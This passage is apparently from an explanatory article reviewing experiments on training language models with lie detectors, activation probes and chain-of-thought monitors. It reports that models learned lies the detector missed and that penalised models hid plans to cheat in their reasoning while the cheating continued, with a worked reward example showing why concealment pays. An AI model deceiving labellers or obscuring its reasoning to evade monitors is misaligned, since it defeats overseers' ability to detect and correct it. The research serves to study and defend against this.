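Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used a reinforcement learning method closely related to GRPO and adjusted the weight on the KL penalty during training to keep the KL divergence from the reference model near 0.15. A fixed weight would have let some models move further from their reference models than others, so differences in deception might have reflected how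 much training each model had effectively received.

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive and that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 99 percent of lies during labeling, this share was 34 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14 percent for the 405-billion-parameter one. The decline with model size was robust for Llama at detection rates of 80 percent or more. For Qwen it was noisier, but still statistically significant at 90 and 99 percent. They ran few experiments on the largest model, so the 14 percent is less certain than the overall trend.

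Undetected lies made up 14 percent of answers even though the detector missed only 1 lie in 100, partly because the two figures used different thresholds. To make the runs comparable, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted an answer as flagged only if the detector scored it above 99.9 percent. In the earlier study, such a threshold caught about 80 percent of the dataset's lies. If it worked equally well here, a model would have to lie in 70 percent of its answers for 14 percent to be undetected lies. But the models trained with the best detectors told few lies that the detector caught, so the detector must have worked less well on their lies than on those in the dataset.

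Selection during training could explain this, but the detector might also do worse on a model's own lies because it was trained on a dataset of lies written by other language models. Some of the undetected lies were also there before reinforcement learning began. For the larger models, training with good detectors brought undetected deception below the reference model's level, so the remaining 14 percent can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

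At detection rates of up to 80 percent, larger reward models were more likely than smaller ones to exploit the labels by scoring undetected lies above honest answers. At higher rates there was no significant trend. The trained models still became more honest with size because the larger reference models lied less, and the KL limit kept the trained models close to them. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared how strongly undetected deception correlated with the reward model's preference for such lies and with the reference model's own deception. The two correlations did not differ significantly in 12 of 14 groups of experiments. This comparison across runs does not isolate the effect of each cause, but it supports starting from an honest model as well as having a good detector.

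The KL limit is also a reason for caution. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that 0.15 is twice the figure reported for the final training run of the open model Olmo 3, but may be lower than in very aggressive training. They found that larger models were more honest after moving about the same distance, so a company that let its models move much further would need to test them again.

### When the detector sees unfamiliar data

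Detectors can also wrongly flag truthful answers. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector and the model on the same kind of data, the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of truthful answers at a detection rate of 90 percent of lies, for every model with more than 1 billion parameters.

False alarms became a serious problem when the detector's training data differed from the model's. In one test, the detector learned from answers written by other language models, while the model trained on answers close to its own style. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high detection rates. In another test, the detector learned from MASK, a separate dataset of prompts that pressure models to lie. For the Qwen models, it wrongly flagged more than 30 percent of truthful answers at a detection rate of 90 percent. Undetected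 deception stayed close to its usual level with the MASK detectors, particularly for larger models, so a developer who checked only for deception would have missed the false alarms.

A false positive rate of 3 percent would give the utility 300 unnecessary reviews for every 10,000 candid reports. At 50 percent it would have 5,000, and the engineers would probably raise the threshold to save money. The detector would then catch fewer lies, and its detection rate could fall to the levels at which Cundy and Gleave's models learned to deceive.

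A developer can avoid the reviews by automatically rejecting every flagged answer. In this version of the experiment, a truthful answer earns −1 if the detector flags it. If f is the share of truthful answers flagged, honesty earns 1 − 2f on average, which is zero when f is one half. Even then, honesty earns more than indiscriminate lying, which earns −0.97 with a 99 percent detector. But the model now has a reason to avoid being flagged even when it tells the truth.

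In preliminary runs, Cundy and Gleave found that deception rose again at detection rates above 90 percent, where false positives became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this increase. In their runs, automatic rejection led to about as much undetected deception as expert review, even when they used the MASK detector and false positives reached roughly 50 percent for one model. Their results are noisy at lower detection rates, but they suggest that the increase doesn't always occur.

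### What the simulated labelers leave out

Every experiment so far used the program that scores an undetected lie exactly 1 point higher than the truth. Real labelers would prefer some lies strongly and others hardly at all. If an undetected lie earned 1 + Δ and the other rewards stayed the same, indiscriminate lying would no longer have a higher expected reward than telling the truth once the detector caught Δ/(2 + Δ) of the lies. That threshold is one third when Δ is 1 and two thirds when Δ is 4. If managers strongly prefer reports that spare them an expensive repair, the utility would need a better detector than these experiments suggest.

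The simulated labels also don't reflect how good an answer is in other respects. Cundy and Gleave note that a real developer would want cheap labelers who can tell a helpful honest answer from a useless one, but DolusChat doesn't measure helpfulness. A real training run might trade some honesty for helpfulness, or improve both, and these experiments can't show which.

Hollinsworth and colleagues list two further simplifications. Their procedure sends each answer to a labeler separately, but real labelers usually compare two answers side by side. Every pair also contains one truthful and one deceptive answer, which would not be true of most real pairs. Constantly comparing lies with truths could make deception either easier to learn or easier to discourage.

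The lies are easy to judge because the background facts show what the model should have said. In one test question, an activist asks how the planning of a protest is going, and the assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. An encouraging answer that left out the leak counted as deceptive. This is similar to the missing backup pump, except that here the judge is given the omitted fact. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test deception about facts known only to the model, or models that reason at length before they answer.

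### A probe as the reward

In these experiments the detector affected only the labels, but a developer can also put a detector's score directly into the reinforcement learning reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Gupta and Jenner (2025) showed models can learn to keep a behaviour while lowering the score of a monitor that reads their activations, if training rewards both. They also report that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with deception probes in the reward, though a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough weight on the probe prevented it.

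One experiment with probes in the reward went well. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model makes up. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Their probes learned from the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that checked claims with a web search. When one probe flagged a claim as a likely hallucination, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored any retraction or correction, and that score became part of the reward.

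The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent compared with the original model, but most of the reduction depended on help while the model was writing. The system flagged doubtful claims, chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, and inserted it into the text. Without this help, the trained model's hallucinations fell by 10 percent, which is the better estimate of how much training changed its ordinary writing.

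Prasad and colleagues also looked for signs that the model was earning reward without becoming more accurate. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just learned to say less. Gemini's judgments didn't clearly favor the old or new answers, and they rated more of the model's retractions and corrections successful as training went on. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so its judgments would miss errors it shares with them. The researchers partly addressed this by checking labels by hand.

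The researchers believe that becoming more accurate was easier for the model than fooling the probes. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't raise the score just by changing the activations the probes read. They also required answers to be readable and on topic. They add that further optimization might change the result.

The difference in rewards may matter as much as these precautions. In DolusChat, an undetected lie earns more than the truth, whereas Prasad and colleagues' reward does not specifically favour a false claim over an accurate correction. A model could still earn reward for a bad correction that fools the probe, but a good correction earns at least as much if the probe works, so there is less pressure towards the bad one.

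The probes were also cheap to use, costing about $3,800 to score answers over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Developers are unlikely to ignore a saving that large, so it is important to learn when such rewards stop working.

### Rewards that read the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Developers may therefore be tempted to penalize a model whenever its reasoning contains a plan to cheat.

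In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) lowered the training score whenever a monitor found signs that the model planned to exploit its reward. According to Cundy and Gleave, the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Zhou and Tao (2026) write in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that the penalty could remove visible evidence of cheating faster than it removed the cheating.

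An invented example shows how the incentive resembles the one in DolusChat. Suppose a model gets a reward of 10 for a program that cheats on its tests and an average of 6 for an honest attempt, because some honest attempts fail. The monitor subtracts 6 if the model's reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. Cheating with a visible plan then earns 4, which is less than honesty earns, but cheating without a visible plan still earns 10 and is the best policy. Doubling the penalty wouldn't change this. If honest attempts also earned 10, or the tests were good enough to make cheating fail, the model would have no reason to prefer cheating.

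Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) study this distinction in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, asking whether rewards for reasoning and rewards for results push in the same direction, are unrelated, or conflict. In the invented program, they conflict because the highest-scoring answer comes from a plan that the monitor penalizes. A reward for careful calculation would usually be aligned with the task, since careful work also tends to produce correct answers. A reward for writing the reasoning in English might be largely unrelated to the task.

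Zhou and Tao report that, when the rewards conflicted in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, training could preserve unwanted behaviour while the model stopped discussing it. They cite results on simple programming problems in particular. This makes the third premise of the general argument easier to test, because a developer can ask before training whether the best-scoring answer would require reasoning that the monitor penalizes. If it would, a falling monitor score isn't good evidence that the behaviour has stopped.

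Anwar and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Their task rewards conflicted with the monitor, but the monitor stayed accurate once they also rewarded informative reasoning. Which behaviour is rewarded therefore matters more than whether a monitor is involved.

Zhou and Tao ran a programming experiment with three training runs for each of two monitors. They found that when the median monitor score was zero, exploit rates ranged from 9.4 to 93.8 percent.

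### Selection or ordinary error

Every detector misses some lies, so an undetected lie from a trained model doesn't by itself show that training favored such lies. One can test for this by comparing how often the detector misses the trained model's lies with how often it misses lies from a model that wasn't trained against it. If the rates are similar, the detector's ordinary errors are enough to explain the missed lies. If the detector misses the trained model's lies much more often, training has probably selected for lies that happen to meet the detector's definition of honesty, unless the detector works badly on that model's writing.

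By this test, GRPO with a weak detector is the clearest case of selection. The detector missed almost all of the model's lies but only 43 percent of those in the dataset. The effect also depended on exploration and on the strength of the KL penalty, as expected if training were responsible. Baker and colleagues' result also points to selection, because the evidence the monitor relied on disappeared while the cheating continued. Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar outcome when they trained with conflicting rewards.

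The false alarms on unfamiliar data are ordinary detector error, because they already appear when the detector labels the training data. The DPO models' lies are also consistent with ordinary error, although Cundy and Gleave did not rule out some adaptation. For the larger Llama models, the measurements can't distinguish selection from lies the reference model already told, or from weaker detector performance on the model's own writing.

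| Training condition | Outcome | Selection or ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave: GRPO, detector catches 57% of lies | 93% of answers deceptive | Selection: almost all the lies pass |
| GRPO, detector catches 95% | 8% deceptive | Too few lies to tell |
| GRPO, detector catches 68%, weak KL penalty | About 90% undetected deception | Selection |
| The same detector, strong KL penalty | Deception falls towards zero | Little left to explain |
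| DPO, detector catches 82% | 15% deceptive | Consistent with ordinary error |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: detector catches 99%, KL near 0.15 | Undetected deception of 34% at 1B parameters, 14% at 405B | Not separated |
| Detector trained on different data | Over 30%, and in one case over 50%, of truthful answers flagged | Ordinary error |
| Prasad and colleagues: probes reward corrections | 10% fewer hallucinations without help from the probes | No sign of selection for errors |
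| Baker and colleagues: penalty for reasoning about cheating | Visible evidence falls faster than cheating | Selection |
| Kaufmann and colleagues: reasoning and task rewards conflict | Unwanted behaviour can continue without being discussed | Selection |
| Zhou and Tao: monitor scores in the reward | Median score of zero, exploits in 9.4% to 93.8% of answers | The score alone can't tell |
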